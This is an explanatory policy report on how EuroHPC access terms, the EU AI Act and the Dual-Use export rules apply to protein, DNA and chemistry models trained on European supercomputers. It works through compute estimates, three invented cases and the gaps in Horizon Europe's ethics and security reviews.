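# How the EU AI Act's research exemption and dual-use export rules apply to biology and chemistry models trained on EuroHPC AI factories

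## The models, the supercomputers and the rules that meet in them

The European Union gives researchers and companies free time on public supercomputers to train AI models, including some that work on proteins, DNA or small molecules. Three sets of rules can apply to such a model. The supercomputer's terms of access bind the team once it applies for time. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies when someone puts a model on the EU market, and it exempts models that exist solely for scientific research. The Dual-Use Regulation applies when someone sends certain sensitive goods, software or technology out of the EU. Which rules apply depends on what the model can do, who shares it and with whom.

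### What the models take in and give out

A biological model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Many have the same design as the language models behind chatbots, because biologists already write sequences as text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each of the twenty common kinds has its own letter. During training, the computer hides some of the letters in a very large number of natural proteins, and the model learns to fill them in. A user can then enter a sequence and get the probability of each amino acid at each position, along with a long list of numbers that summarises the protein. Biologists use these outputs to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to guess what an unfamiliar protein does. *HyPLM Technical Report* (2026) describes protein models with a few hundred million parameters as everyday tools for this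 work. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Their final values are the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Other protein models learn to predict the next letter and can therefore write new proteins from scratch. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), cites ProGen, which produced working enzymes, some of them only 31% identical to natural ones. DNA models work the same way, but with a four-letter alphabet and much longer sequences. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, can score the effect of a mutation or generate sequences around a million letters long.

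A chemistry model learns mainly from molecular data, and it predicts the properties of molecules or proposes new ones. Small molecules have no natural reading order, which makes them harder to model than proteins or DNA, according to the description of EuroHPC JU's *AtomBagFM* project. A common workaround is SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a string of characters. A molecule generator writes new strings of this kind. In REINVENT, a public generator from the drug company AstraZeneca, a chemical language model proposes molecules, and a second training stage rewards those with the properties the user wants. Some chemistry models do not generate molecules. *Self-supervised learning of molecular representations from millions of tandem mass spectra* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such model, DreaMS, which has 116 million parameters. It takes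 in the pattern of fragment masses that a laboratory instrument records and returns 1,024 numbers that describe the molecule's structure.

The EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, has given time to projects of all these kinds. *chaRNABert*, a language model for RNA, had 50,000 node-hours on the Italian machine Leonardo in 2024 and 2025. A node is one server, usually with four AI chips. The company Syngens had 35,000 node-hours on LUMI, in Finland, for *Expanding AI-based DNA Design Platform to all Domains of Life using EuroHPC*, a project to extend its platform beyond bacteria. *Next generation models for AI-Driven Drug Design* used 50,000 node-hours on LUMI to work on successors to REINVENT. The team behind DreaMS has 90,000 more node-hours for *DreaMS-Mol*, which is meant to propose structures for molecules that are not in any library.

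The project descriptions often omit the size of the model, and the sizes they do give vary widely. EuroHPC JU's *Emergent Inpainting Capabilities in Large-Scale Protein Language Models* describes a planned protein model with 980 million parameters. CureCraft, a company in Türkiye, plans one with 273 billion on the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5, followed by an open version with about 10 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *A Frontier-Scale Protein Language Foundation Model for Conditional De Novo Enzyme Design*.

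Some biosecurity experts worry that abilities like these could help someone make a pathogen or toxic chemical more dangerous. A model that predicts how mutations change a virus can help vaccine designers prepare for new variants, but it could also help someone create a variant that escapes immunity. Companies that make DNA to order have largely screened orders for similarity to known hazardous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that a model may produce a sequence that looks quite different but has the same function. In chemistry, researchers changed the goal of a drug-discovery model from low toxicity to high, and within hours it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. These were only computer-generated candidates, and laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier. No published study has yet shown an AI-designed new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. Most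 biological and chemistry models are probably of little use to an attacker. Identifying the exceptions takes a hazard review, in which someone with the power to set conditions or refuse examines whether a model could help cause serious biological or chemical harm.

### EuroHPC and its AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys supercomputers together with European governments and allocates the EU's share of computing time on them. It was established in 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). About €4.1 billion of its budget comes from EU programmes, and national governments match the EU's contributions.

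EuroHPC JU has procured twelve supercomputers so far, according to its *Our Supercomputers*. It owns or co-owns them, but each stands at a national supercomputing centre, called the hosting centre, which operates it and sets its user rules. The Finnish centre CSC hosts LUMI, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany operates JUPITER. JUPITER can do a billion billion operations a second and held fifth place in the world ranking of November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). National governments pay much of the cost of the machines. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a €388 million machine for Finland, according to Stanciuc's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (2026).

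Governments that help pay for a supercomputer also get time on it to allocate, so teams can reach the same machine through EuroHPC or a national programme. *FuLG* (2024), a collection of Romanian text for training language models, used time on LUMI from both a EuroHPC call and the Czech education ministry. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein language models, ran partly at Jülich on time from the German Gauss Centre for Supercomputing. A team with a national allocation must follow the national programme's terms, which may differ from EuroHPC's.

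An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputing site with AI-optimised machines and support services for companies and researchers. A June 2024 amendment to EuroHPC's founding regulation provides the legal basis. The largest factories will have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors each, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). EuroHPC JU counted 19 AI factories in 16 countries and 13 "antennas" in June 2026, and its *AI Factories* page still gave both totals at the start of December. Germany, Spain and Poland have two factories each. An antenna gives users in its country secure remote access to the AI factories' computers, according to the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries*.

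A factory on this list may not have its own new computer yet. In *EuroHPC AI Factories*, Axner (2026) linked three of the 19 factories to machines that EuroHPC had already bought or ordered with AI in mind (JUPITER, the French Alice Recoque and the Greek Daedalus) and one to an upgrade of MareNostrum 5. The other fifteen were to get new systems. Alice Recoque is not due until 2027. The projects described above have computing time on Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5, which are all older than the AI factory programme.

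### Three sets of rules

The table sets out who has to act under each set of rules, and when.

| Rules | What triggers them | Who carries the duty | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC access terms | Applying for computing time and accepting it | The applicant and the project's users | EuroHPC and the hosting centre |
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | Placing a general-purpose AI model or an AI system on the EU market, or putting a system into service | Mainly the provider | The European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most AI systems |
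| Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) | Exporting an item on the EU's control list, or an unlisted item with a suspect end use | The exporter | National licensing and customs authorities |

Computing time under EuroHPC's calls is free. According to EuroHPC JU, users generally commit in return to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report when the allocation ends. The amount of time and the depth of the review depend on the access mode, the route by which a project applies.

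The AI Act is a market law that, according to the European Commission, aims to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market. Most of its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, which can include releasing it for free. The heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It is debatable whether a model that processes only DNA sequences can meet that description.

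The Dual-Use Regulation controls exports of dual-use items from the EU. These are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, including uses in biological or chemical weapons. Items listed in Annex I of the regulation need an export licence. Unlisted items can also need one under a catch-all control because of their intended end use, for example in a weapons programme. Emailing a file to someone outside the EU, or making it available for them to download, can be an export.

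Usually, only the access terms apply when a model is trained on a EuroHPC machine. Later uploading the weights to a public website may raise questions under both the AI Act and the dual-use export rules. These questions are independent, so a model that falls under the AI Act's research exemption can still need an export licence.

### Estimating training compute

The AI Act and the Commission's guidance on it use training compute as one measure of a model, with thresholds in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. EuroHPC, for its part, allots time in node-hours or GPU-hours, a GPU being the type of chip that does most AI training. A project team therefore needs to convert one into the other. The usual estimate is:

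training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is the unit in which the model processes data, often one amino acid, one DNA letter or one character of a SMILES string. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. Each token counts every time the model processes it, so five passes over the same data take five times as much computation as one.

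An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. Over an hour, that comes to about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU. Dividing a model's total training FLOP by this figure gives the number of GPU-hours needed. On an older chip, such as the A100-generation GPUs in Leonardo, the same job takes roughly three times as many GPU-hours.

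The result is accurate to within about a factor of two for an ordinary model. It leaves out failed runs and trial experiments, as well as the extra computation needed to compare distant positions in a long sequence, which can matter for DNA models. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

EuroHPC's site lists CureCraft's award as 600,000 "node hours", but the project's own description uses GPU-hours for the same figure. The same mismatch occurs in EuroHPC JU's *Abkarino*, a text-only chemistry model on Leonardo with an award of 610,000. Each node has four GPUs, so the two readings differ by a factor of four.

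Officials can also use the formula to check whether a plan's figures are consistent. At the H100 rate, 600,000 GPU-hours come to about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train a 273-billion-parameter model on about 530 billion tokens, if it uses all its parameters for every token. CureCraft's planned corpus has some 350 billion sequences, and a typical protein is a few hundred amino acids long, so this budget would cover well under 1% of the data. Even if the allocation is in node-hours, it would cover only a few per cent. An assessor would have reason to ask whether the company intends to use only part of the model at any time, or to train on a small sample of the corpus.

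### Three invented cases

The three projects below are invented. They return at each later step, and their figures follow from the formula above.

| Invented case | Model | Training data | Training compute | GPU-hours | Plan for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: a university consortium | DNA model, 30 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 250,000 | Open release of the weights |
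| Case 2: a start-up | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP | About 12,500 | Sale as an online service |
| Case 3: a small company | Molecule generator, 100 million parameters | 5 billion tokens | 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | About 2 | Transfer to a partner outside the EU |

Case 1 is large for academic biology, but a EuroHPC award could cover it. Its 250,000 GPU-hours equal 62,500 node-hours on a machine with four H100-class chips per node, and a thousand such chips would finish the run in about ten days. EuroHPC JU's *Phylogenetic Genome Foundation Model*, a real DNA project, has 39,200 node-hours on Leonardo's older chips. Evo 2, whose largest version has 40 billion parameters, took about six times as much compute as case 1. The consortium wants to put the weights on a public website, where anyone in any country could download them and train them further on their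 own data.

The start-up in case 2 keeps its weights on its own servers. Customers send in a protein sequence and receive predictions or new designs, so the company can see who uses the model and cut a customer off. The model's training compute is ordinary for the field. *HyPLM Technical Report* gives 4 to 6 trillion training tokens for recent protein models of about 600 million parameters, which is 1.4 to 2.2 × 10²² FLOP by the formula. Case 2 has a bigger model and less data, and its compute is in the middle of that range.

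Case 3 hardly needs a supercomputer. The real generator in *A Foundation Chemical Language Model for Comprehensive Fragment-Based Drug Discovery* (2025) has 42.7 million parameters and can be trained and run on a consumer graphics card, where it produces more than a thousand molecules a second. The small company applies for EuroHPC time to try hundreds of variants, and plans to send the weights of the best one to its partner abroad. If EuroHPC refused, the company could still train the model on a desktop computer.

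## Applying for computing time: what the access terms ask and check

A team that wants EuroHPC time for a biology or chemistry model first chooses one of four access modes for AI projects. None of the modes' call pages mentions a hazard review. Reviewers check that the applicant is eligible and that the software suits the machine. For the largest company requests and for scientific projects, outside experts also judge the quality of the plan. The call pages are only summaries, so before applying, a team should check for stricter rules in the binding conditions, which are in EuroHPC's Access Policy and each mode's Terms of Reference.

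### The four AI access modes

Three of the modes, Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale, are for companies. The fourth, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, is mainly for researchers and public bodies. In April 2025, EuroHPC added new modes to its Access Policy, according to EuroCC's *EuroHPC JU big announcement for Europe's AI ecosystem* (2025). The company modes can take up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time and the science mode up to 25%, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a presentation for applicants.

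| Access mode | Who may apply | Computing time | What reviewers check | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | SMEs, start-ups and companies new to supercomputers | A small amount, for one to three months | Eligibility and technical fit | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | SMEs and start-ups with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, for one to three months | First come, first served, with no expert panel mentioned | 4 working days |
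| Large Scale | Companies | More than 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to a year | Technical fit and expert review | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects | A fixed amount, for six months | Technical fit and expert review on three criteria | 1 month after a cut-off date |

To apply for Playground access, a company sends a short application explaining why its project suits the call. EuroHPC handles applications in the order they arrive and does not compare them, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Successful applicants get time on one machine and guidance from the AI factory that hosts it.

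Fast Lane works in much the same way on a larger scale. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets a limit of 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 7.2 × 10²² FLOP on H100 chips, which is four times the compute used for the training run in case 2. EuroHPC JU mentions a panel of experts in its presentation only for the next access mode up.

That mode, Large Scale, covers requests above 50,000 GPU-hours, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. It has two cut-off dates a month, and proposals must pass a technical and a peer review, according to Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a listing that reproduces EuroHPC's call text. The same text gives a ceiling of 339,000 GPU-hours a month on MareNostrum 5, enough over a year for sixteen training runs like case 1. Reviewers would have the same ten working days for a request of that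 size. MareNostrum 5 and LUMI are closed to new Large Scale awards because of heavy demand, so a company may have to use another machine.

All three company modes are free for AI start-ups and other SMEs. Larger companies can buy time commercially, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. According to EuroHPC JU, companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's funder of start-ups, pass without further evaluation and get priority.

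AI for Science is open to researchers whether or not a public programme funds them. Its three criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. According to the call page from EuroHPC JU (2025), every proposal gets a technical review and an expert review, and those that pass receive computing time in order of arrival. The last cut-off date in 2026 is 11 December.

EU-funded research projects may be an exception. According to the June 2025 presentation by EuroHPC JU, their applications pass "without further evaluation" and go to the front of the queue. This seems to conflict with the call page, and the Terms of Reference should settle which is right. If the exception applies, an EU-funded project gets computing time with no scientific review by EuroHPC, and any earlier review of its hazards would have come from the funder's ethics checks.

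### Whether reviewers could refuse a hazardous project

The full call details that EuroHPC JU issued in 2024 for an earlier AI mode, which had the same three criteria, show how an expert review works. A peer-review office first checks the online form and the project plan for administrative errors. The hosting centre then judges whether the project is technically feasible and can reject it. Two independent experts score the proposal from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and it needs at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total.

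The word "ethical" is one of two phrases in these documents that could give a reviewer a reason to consider hazards. AI for Science is meant to support AI for research "with a focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence", and EuroHPC JU (2025) used similar wording for the earlier mode. Neither call page defines the word, and ethics is not one of the three criteria. An applicant could reasonably take it to mean fairness, privacy or transparency, which are more familiar subjects of AI ethics than pathogens.

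The other phrase is more useful. Under the innovation and impact criterion, the 2024 experts were to assess a project's "potential impacts and contributions", which doesn't exclude harmful impacts. An expert who thought a model would help people make viruses more dangerous could give the project a 2 on this criterion, and it would fail even with full marks on the other two.

There are good reasons to doubt that this happens reliably. The 2024 definition groups impacts with innovation and contributions, which suggests that "impacts" means benefits. The experts must be recognised and independent, but the call details do not require any of them to know about biosecurity. The call details also provide only for acceptance or rejection, so an expert who wanted a team to leave certain virus sequences out of the training data, or to keep the finished weights private, could not make that a condition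 of the award.

A refusal on these grounds might also be hard to defend. Access should be equitable for all users and allocated transparently, according to a presentation of EuroHPC's access principles by ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence centre. A rejected applicant could fairly object that no published criterion mentioned hazards and that the application included no questions about them.

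EuroHPC's general approach to research also favours publication. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* says that any European organisation can apply to do open science, meaning research whose results are openly available. According to ENCCS, companies doing open research and innovation similarly had to publish what they achieved with the machine. These rules do not specifically require a team to release its weights, but a reviewer may well count a planned open release in the project's favour, even though it would be the main source of risk for a hazardous model.

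### What users agree to

Successful applicants accept EuroHPC's conditions for the award, and each user accepts the hosting centre's rules. CINECA, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, has published detailed rules, dated May 2024. The table compares them with EuroHPC's call documents. "Explicit" means a clause deals with the subject directly. "Could be stretched" means someone would have to read a clause broadly to apply it to a hazardous model.

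| Subject | What the documents provide | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical hazards | No mention | Silence |
| Export control | No mention | Silence |
| Ethics | AI for Science focuses on "ethical" AI, which the call page does not define | Could be stretched |
| Military use | Applicants in the 2024 mode promised not to use their results for it | Explicit |
| Illegal use | CINECA bans anything illegal under local, national or international law | Explicit |
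| AI Act | CINECA bans any use that the Act does not allow | Explicit |
| Nationality | CINECA may restrict access by citizens of certain countries | Explicit |
| Monitoring | CINECA may use stored information for monitoring and security | Could be stretched |
| Suspension | CINECA may suspend users and prohibit software that it reasonably considers a security threat | Could be stretched |
| Final report | Teams in the 2024 mode had to report their results within three months of finishing | Could be stretched |

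The ban on illegal use would cover work on a biological or chemical weapon. It would not stop a university from training a model that predicts how a virus could escape immunity, because that research is normally legal. The AI Act clause probably adds little for these models, because the practices the Act prohibits, such as social scoring, do not include training a hazardous biological model.

CINECA also requires people to use the machine only for the purpose for which it opened their account, a less conspicuous rule that may matter more. If a team received time for a model of crop genomes and then added a large collection of human viruses to its training data, it would have departed from the project that the reviewers approved, and CINECA could act without deciding how dangerous the new model was. But a broad project description weakens the rule, since a team that applied to train on "all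 available genomes" could include the viruses without breaking it.

CINECA's powers to monitor and suspend come from the security part of its policy, where the surrounding clauses cover computer viruses, stolen passwords and programs that disrupt the machine. In that setting, "security threat" most naturally means a threat to the computer system. CINECA could try to apply the phrase to a biological model, but a user would have a good argument that it meant something else. The policy also allows staff to use stored information for monitoring, but does not require them to check what a job is training. Without checking, they may be unable to tell a model trained on data from dangerous viruses from one trained on wheat data, since both can occupy a set of GPUs for some weeks and write large files to disk.

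If CINECA finds a breach, it notifies the user in writing. It can withdraw access if the breach continues or is serious enough, and it can take legal action. Users are liable for damage they cause by breaking the rules, unless the damage results from simple negligence. CINECA also prohibits activity that causes it "material or moral damage", which might include harm to its reputation from a scandal over a dangerous model, although the model would already exist by then.

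These powers also weaken when the project ends. Users keep their data, and CINECA gives them a limited period to download it before deleting their personal workspace. Once the team has downloaded the weights to its own computers, suspending an account no longer prevents anyone from using or sharing them.

Hosting centres' rules differ in focus. Discoverer (2024), which covers the Bulgarian supercomputer of the same name, sets the machine aside primarily for public research and innovation and limits commercial work to 20% of its total resources. Such a limit affects how many companies can use the machine, but it does not distinguish hazardous projects from harmless ones.

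### Users outside the EU

EuroHPC decides eligibility by where an organisation is established, and many eligible organisations are outside the EU. For its older machines, EuroHPC JU's list of eligible countries includes Israel, Switzerland, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. For machines bought after 2020, the country must belong to the EU or be associated with a current EU programme, either Horizon Europe or Digital Europe. CureCraft, in Türkiye, is one of the non-EU companies with an award.

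At CINECA, a project's principal investigator can add collaborators to the account, subject to any restrictions the centre places on citizens of certain countries. Such a restriction might keep someone off the machine, but it would not prevent an approved user from emailing them the weights later. Neither EuroHPC's call pages nor CINECA's policy includes a warning that sending the weights could require an export licence.

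### What EuroHPC learns afterwards

In the 2024 mode, the principal investigator had to submit a final report within three months of finishing, covering the results and the team's experience of using the machine. If a team did not submit one, EuroHPC could disqualify every member of the research group from future calls. The current Playground and Large Scale calls also have final report templates, and Large Scale has one for a progress report.

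A progress report could help EuroHPC notice a change of direction while the team is still training. A final report comes too late for that, but an official could use it to find out what the model can do and whether the team has released it. Under the 2024 rules, EuroHPC JU could publish the report and the team members' names from one year after the allocation ended. A team with sensitive results should therefore ask EuroHPC how to handle them before it writes the report.

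EuroHPC is replacing the online system through which teams apply. Its governing board approved the choice of a tender for a peer-review platform in a decision published in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* in November 2026. Teams that apply in 2027 may find different questions on the form.

### Whether use is limited to civil purposes

The clearest restriction on military use is in the 2024 call details, under the heading "Dissemination", where the applicant promises not to use the project's results "for military purposes". Because the promise covers results, it still applies after the computing time runs out. A company that trained a molecule generator under those terms could not later use it in a weapons project.

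The call details do not define a military purpose, so it is unclear whether a vaccine model for an army medical service would count. The promise binds only the applicant, not people who download openly released weights. It also does not cover terrorists and lone attackers, who are a large part of the concern about biological models. It may not apply to the four current access modes, so a team with a defence partner would need to check the Terms of Reference of its own call for an equivalent clause.

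The opening recitals of EuroHPC's founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), list mostly civil uses, such as personalised medicine, weather forecasting and drug design. Recitals explain a law's aims but do not bind users, so a legal restriction to civil use only would have to be in the regulation's articles on access or in the Access Policy.

The two later amendments mainly gave EuroHPC new tasks. The Council of the European Union's (2024) text for the 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC to appoint AI factories and create a new access mode for AI start-ups and researchers. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) replaced the paragraph on EuroHPC's wider aims. EuroHPC is now to promote the use of European technologies in systems that serve scientific, societal, environmental, industrial and "security-use"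 needs. Security could include policing and cyber defence as well as military work, but the paragraph does not give any particular user permission to do military research.

Announcements about the AI factories point more openly towards defence. *EU boosts European AI developers with the AI Factories call for proposals* (2024) lists "defence and aerospace" among the sectors for which the factories will help develop applications. A list of strategic sectors that EuroHPC JU presented in June 2025 included space and cybersecurity but not defence.

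These statements can both be true, because a defence company can do civil work, for instance on aircraft maintenance, and a government can set different terms for its own share of a machine. But the word "defence" in an announcement does not amount to permission, and a team with a military partner would be wise to get EuroHPC's answer in writing before it accepts an award.

A strict civil-use rule would leave most of the problem with biological models unsolved. A model that predicts immune escape for a vaccine designer is an entirely civil project, but it is hazardous because of what someone else could do with it.

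### Whether the gigafactories will be different

The EU also plans AI gigafactories, which are much larger sites led by industry. EuroHPC and national governments will help fund them by buying computing time. EuroHPC expects to select up to seven in early 2027, and they should begin operating within 18 months of selection, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Each must have the computing power of at least 75,000 H100 chips. At the rate used for the three cases, a site of that size could in principle complete case 1's training in less than four hours.

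EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) emphasises security, mostly against foreign control. The coordinator must be EU-controlled and the site must be under EU jurisdiction. The operator must keep data from its core activities in the EU and protect it from unauthorised access by third countries. In answers to questions about the scheme, EuroHPC JU explained that the law also restricts which foreign organisations may join a consortium.

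These measures could reduce one biological risk by making the weights of a hazardous model harder to steal. But they don't require anyone to decide whether a customer should train the model. They could also make that decision harder, because the tender promises users "exclusive control" of their data and models, and a customer might cite this if an operator wanted to examine a training run.

The tender also describes a gigafactory as a "trusted environment for innovation governed by European values and law". An operator could cite that phrase to justify its own hazard policy, but the phrase does not require one.

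The rules may also vary by country. According to EuroHPC JU, national governments will manage and allocate the computing capacity they receive in return for their contributions. One government could require a hazard review for biological models while another offered time at the same site without one. The amended regulation focuses more on who benefits than on hazard review. During the negotiations, the Council of the European Union (2025) clarified the conditions for giving start-ups and SMEs computing time. Agreements with countries outside the EU can also determine whether companies controlled from those countries may use a gigafactory.

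### The three cases

The university consortium in case 1 belongs in AI for Science, because the Large Scale call sends academic applicants there. Its difficulty is getting a large enough award. It needs about 62,500 node-hours on a machine with four H100-class chips per node. In 2024, the earlier AI mode gave each project a fixed 32,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5, about half of what the consortium needs. The award on Leonardo was larger, at 50,000 node-hours, but that machine's older chips would have completed only about a quarter of the run.

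Case 1 therefore does not fit within a single award of the 2024 size, and the consortium should check the current figure for its chosen machine before writing the proposal. If the award is still about 32,000 node-hours, the consortium could cut the model from 30 billion to 15 billion parameters. The run would then need about 31,250 node-hours, which leaves almost nothing for failed attempts.

The alternative is one of EuroHPC's traditional modes for large scientific projects, Regular Access or Extreme Scale Access. Both last twelve months, but decisions take up to four months for Regular Access and six for Extreme Scale Access, according to IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. Their 2026 deadlines have passed. JUPITER would be a natural choice, since its chips are of the same generation as the H100. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025) lists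 527,040 hours on offer there and a minimum request of 25,000. If those are node-hours, case 1 would need about 12% of the total, so the consortium would also have to check the maximum for one project.

Two experts would probably read the consortium's proposal, unless EU funding allowed it to skip that step. They might ask which viruses are in the training data and what could happen after an open release, but the published criteria do not call for either question. If the consortium had made the 2024 promise about military use, it would have to keep its own work civilian, but it could not control what others did with the downloaded weights.

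The start-up in case 2 can use Fast Lane. Its 12,500 GPU-hours are a quarter of the limit, and six GPUs running almost continuously could finish the work within the three months allowed. The company can expect an answer in four working days. Its plan to sell access to the model is consistent with Fast Lane's purpose of supporting innovation by small companies. The assessment does not cover its customers, so any checks on who they are and what they ask the model to design will be up to the company.

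The small company in case 3 would apply through Playground. Even 500 variants, at about two GPU-hours a run, would need only about 1,000 GPU-hours. The company could have access within two working days, after a check of its eligibility and software. This project gets the lightest review of the three because EuroHPC bases the depth of review on the amount of computing time and the type of applicant. Those criteria are sensible for sharing a scarce machine, but they are a poor guide to hazard. A molecule generator small enough for a desktop computer can propose toxic compounds, while a far larger protein model may be of no use to an attacker.

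The company's plan to send the weights to a partner outside the EU would not affect its place in the queue. If it trained on Leonardo, it might be able to add the partner's staff to its account, as long as CINECA had no restriction on their nationality. An award of computing time would not determine whether the company could lawfully give them the model.

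## Hazard reviews that come from the funder, the university or the state

A project that gets EuroHPC time without a hazard review may still face one from its funder, its university or a national authority. The most detailed of these reviews is for grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's funding programme for civil research and innovation. Applicants must assess their project's ethics and security, and the funder can set conditions or refuse the money. A team with computing time but no such grant does not go through these checks.

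### What grant applicants have to declare

Applicants answer the first questions themselves in an online form. The table lists the entries in the European Commission's *Standard Application Form (HE RI)* (2024) that matter most for a biology or chemistry model.

| Subject | What the applicant answers or declares | How it applies to a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Whether the project develops or uses AI and, if so, whether this raises concerns about human rights and values | The first answer is always yes, but the question does not mention weapons |
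| Health and safety | Whether the project involves substances or processes that may harm people, including through later use of the results | Fits laboratory work best; could be stretched to a model's designs |
| Misuse | Whether the results could be misused and, if so, for crime, terrorism or chemical or biological weapons | The most direct question about hazard |
| Civil focus | That the project has an exclusive focus on civil applications | A vaccine model qualifies, however hazardous it is |
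| Dual-use items | That the team will comply with the Dual-Use Regulation and obtain any licences | The team has to work out whether its model is a dual-use item |
| Exports | Whether the project will send personal data, or material "other than data", out of the EU | Model weights seem to fit neither description |

The gap in the export questions may be an oversight. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) tells its researchers to count exports of non-personal data, which would include model weights, under the form's heading for non-EU countries. A team that reads the form literally could leave the weights out.

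The civil-focus declaration concerns the team's intentions. A project to develop dual-use technology can still get a grant if the technology is meant for civil applications, according to the European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2024).

Since June 2026, the civil-only rule has had an exception for the Accelerator, the European Innovation Council's scheme for start-ups and small companies. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) opened the scheme to projects with potential dual-use applications. The Council marked the change with a €100 million scheme for defence innovation, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. Some of the Council's award winners skip EuroHPC's evaluation, so the grant stage may be the only point at which an outsider considers the hazards of their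 work.

Applicants who answer yes to the AI question find more detailed questions in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021). Most of them concern discrimination, human control and whether people know they are dealing with a machine. A broader question covers negative social or environmental impacts from a system's intended applications or from "plausible alternative uses". A protein model that could help someone redesign a toxin has such an alternative use, although the guide's examples are effects on democracy, the labour market and mass surveillance. An applicant who answers yes must describe safeguards for every phase, including after deployment.

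### The ethics appraisal

Ethics experts then check what the applicants have written, during or shortly after the scientific evaluation, but only for proposals that have a chance of funding. According to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), two experts read each of these proposals in full, unless an earlier check found no ethics issues or the proposal's subject means it goes straight to a full assessment. The experts can clear the proposal, clear it with conditions or send it on for a full assessment. The conditions can require the team to appoint an independent ethics adviser.

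The full assessment is for serious or complex issues and takes place before anyone signs the grant agreement. At least four external experts take part, according to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a Commission presentation by Fernandez-Ranada (2026). They can write requirements into the grant and order checks while the project is running. They can declare a project ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, reserved for exceptional cases where no suitable requirements can solve the problem. The Horizon Europe Regulation (European Union, 2025, consolidated version) then requires the funder to reject the project, or terminate it if it has already started.

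These are strong powers, but the experts might not use them against a hazardous biological model. Fernandez-Ranada assigns misuse for crime, terrorism or biological and chemical weapons to a separate security procedure. The ethics experts deal with other misuse, such as surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. The same presentation's advice on AI is about bias and accessibility. An ethics expert who noticed that a model could help someone alter a virus might reasonably assume that a security colleague was dealing with it.

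The division is less strict in other guidance. The University of Ljubljana, for example, lists potential misuse as an example of a serious and complex ethics issue. A team with a hazardous model would do best to describe the risk in both parts of the form, so that both groups of reviewers see it.

### The security scrutiny

The security procedure also starts with the applicant's own answers. If the Commission has flagged a funding call's topic as security-sensitive, every proposal under it goes directly to full scrutiny. Other proposals first go through screening, and only those that seem likely to need safeguards go on to full scrutiny, according to Misiak (2026) in *Security Appraisal*. The Commission carries out the scrutiny with security experts from national governments.

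Most topics in Horizon Europe's civil security programme carry the flag, but a DNA model is more likely to be funded through a health or digital call. If that call has no flag, the national experts review the model only if the screening selects it. Selection is less likely if the applicant sees no potential for misuse and answers no to the question about it.

The experts who scrutinise a proposal may find no concern, set security requirements that become part of the grant agreement, or judge the proposal too sensitive to fund. For an AI model, the most useful requirement is probably a limit on who may receive a given result. Only the consortium, the Commission and approved people with a need to know may receive a result labelled "sensitive for security reasons". If the experts applied that label to the model's weights, the team could not release them openly.

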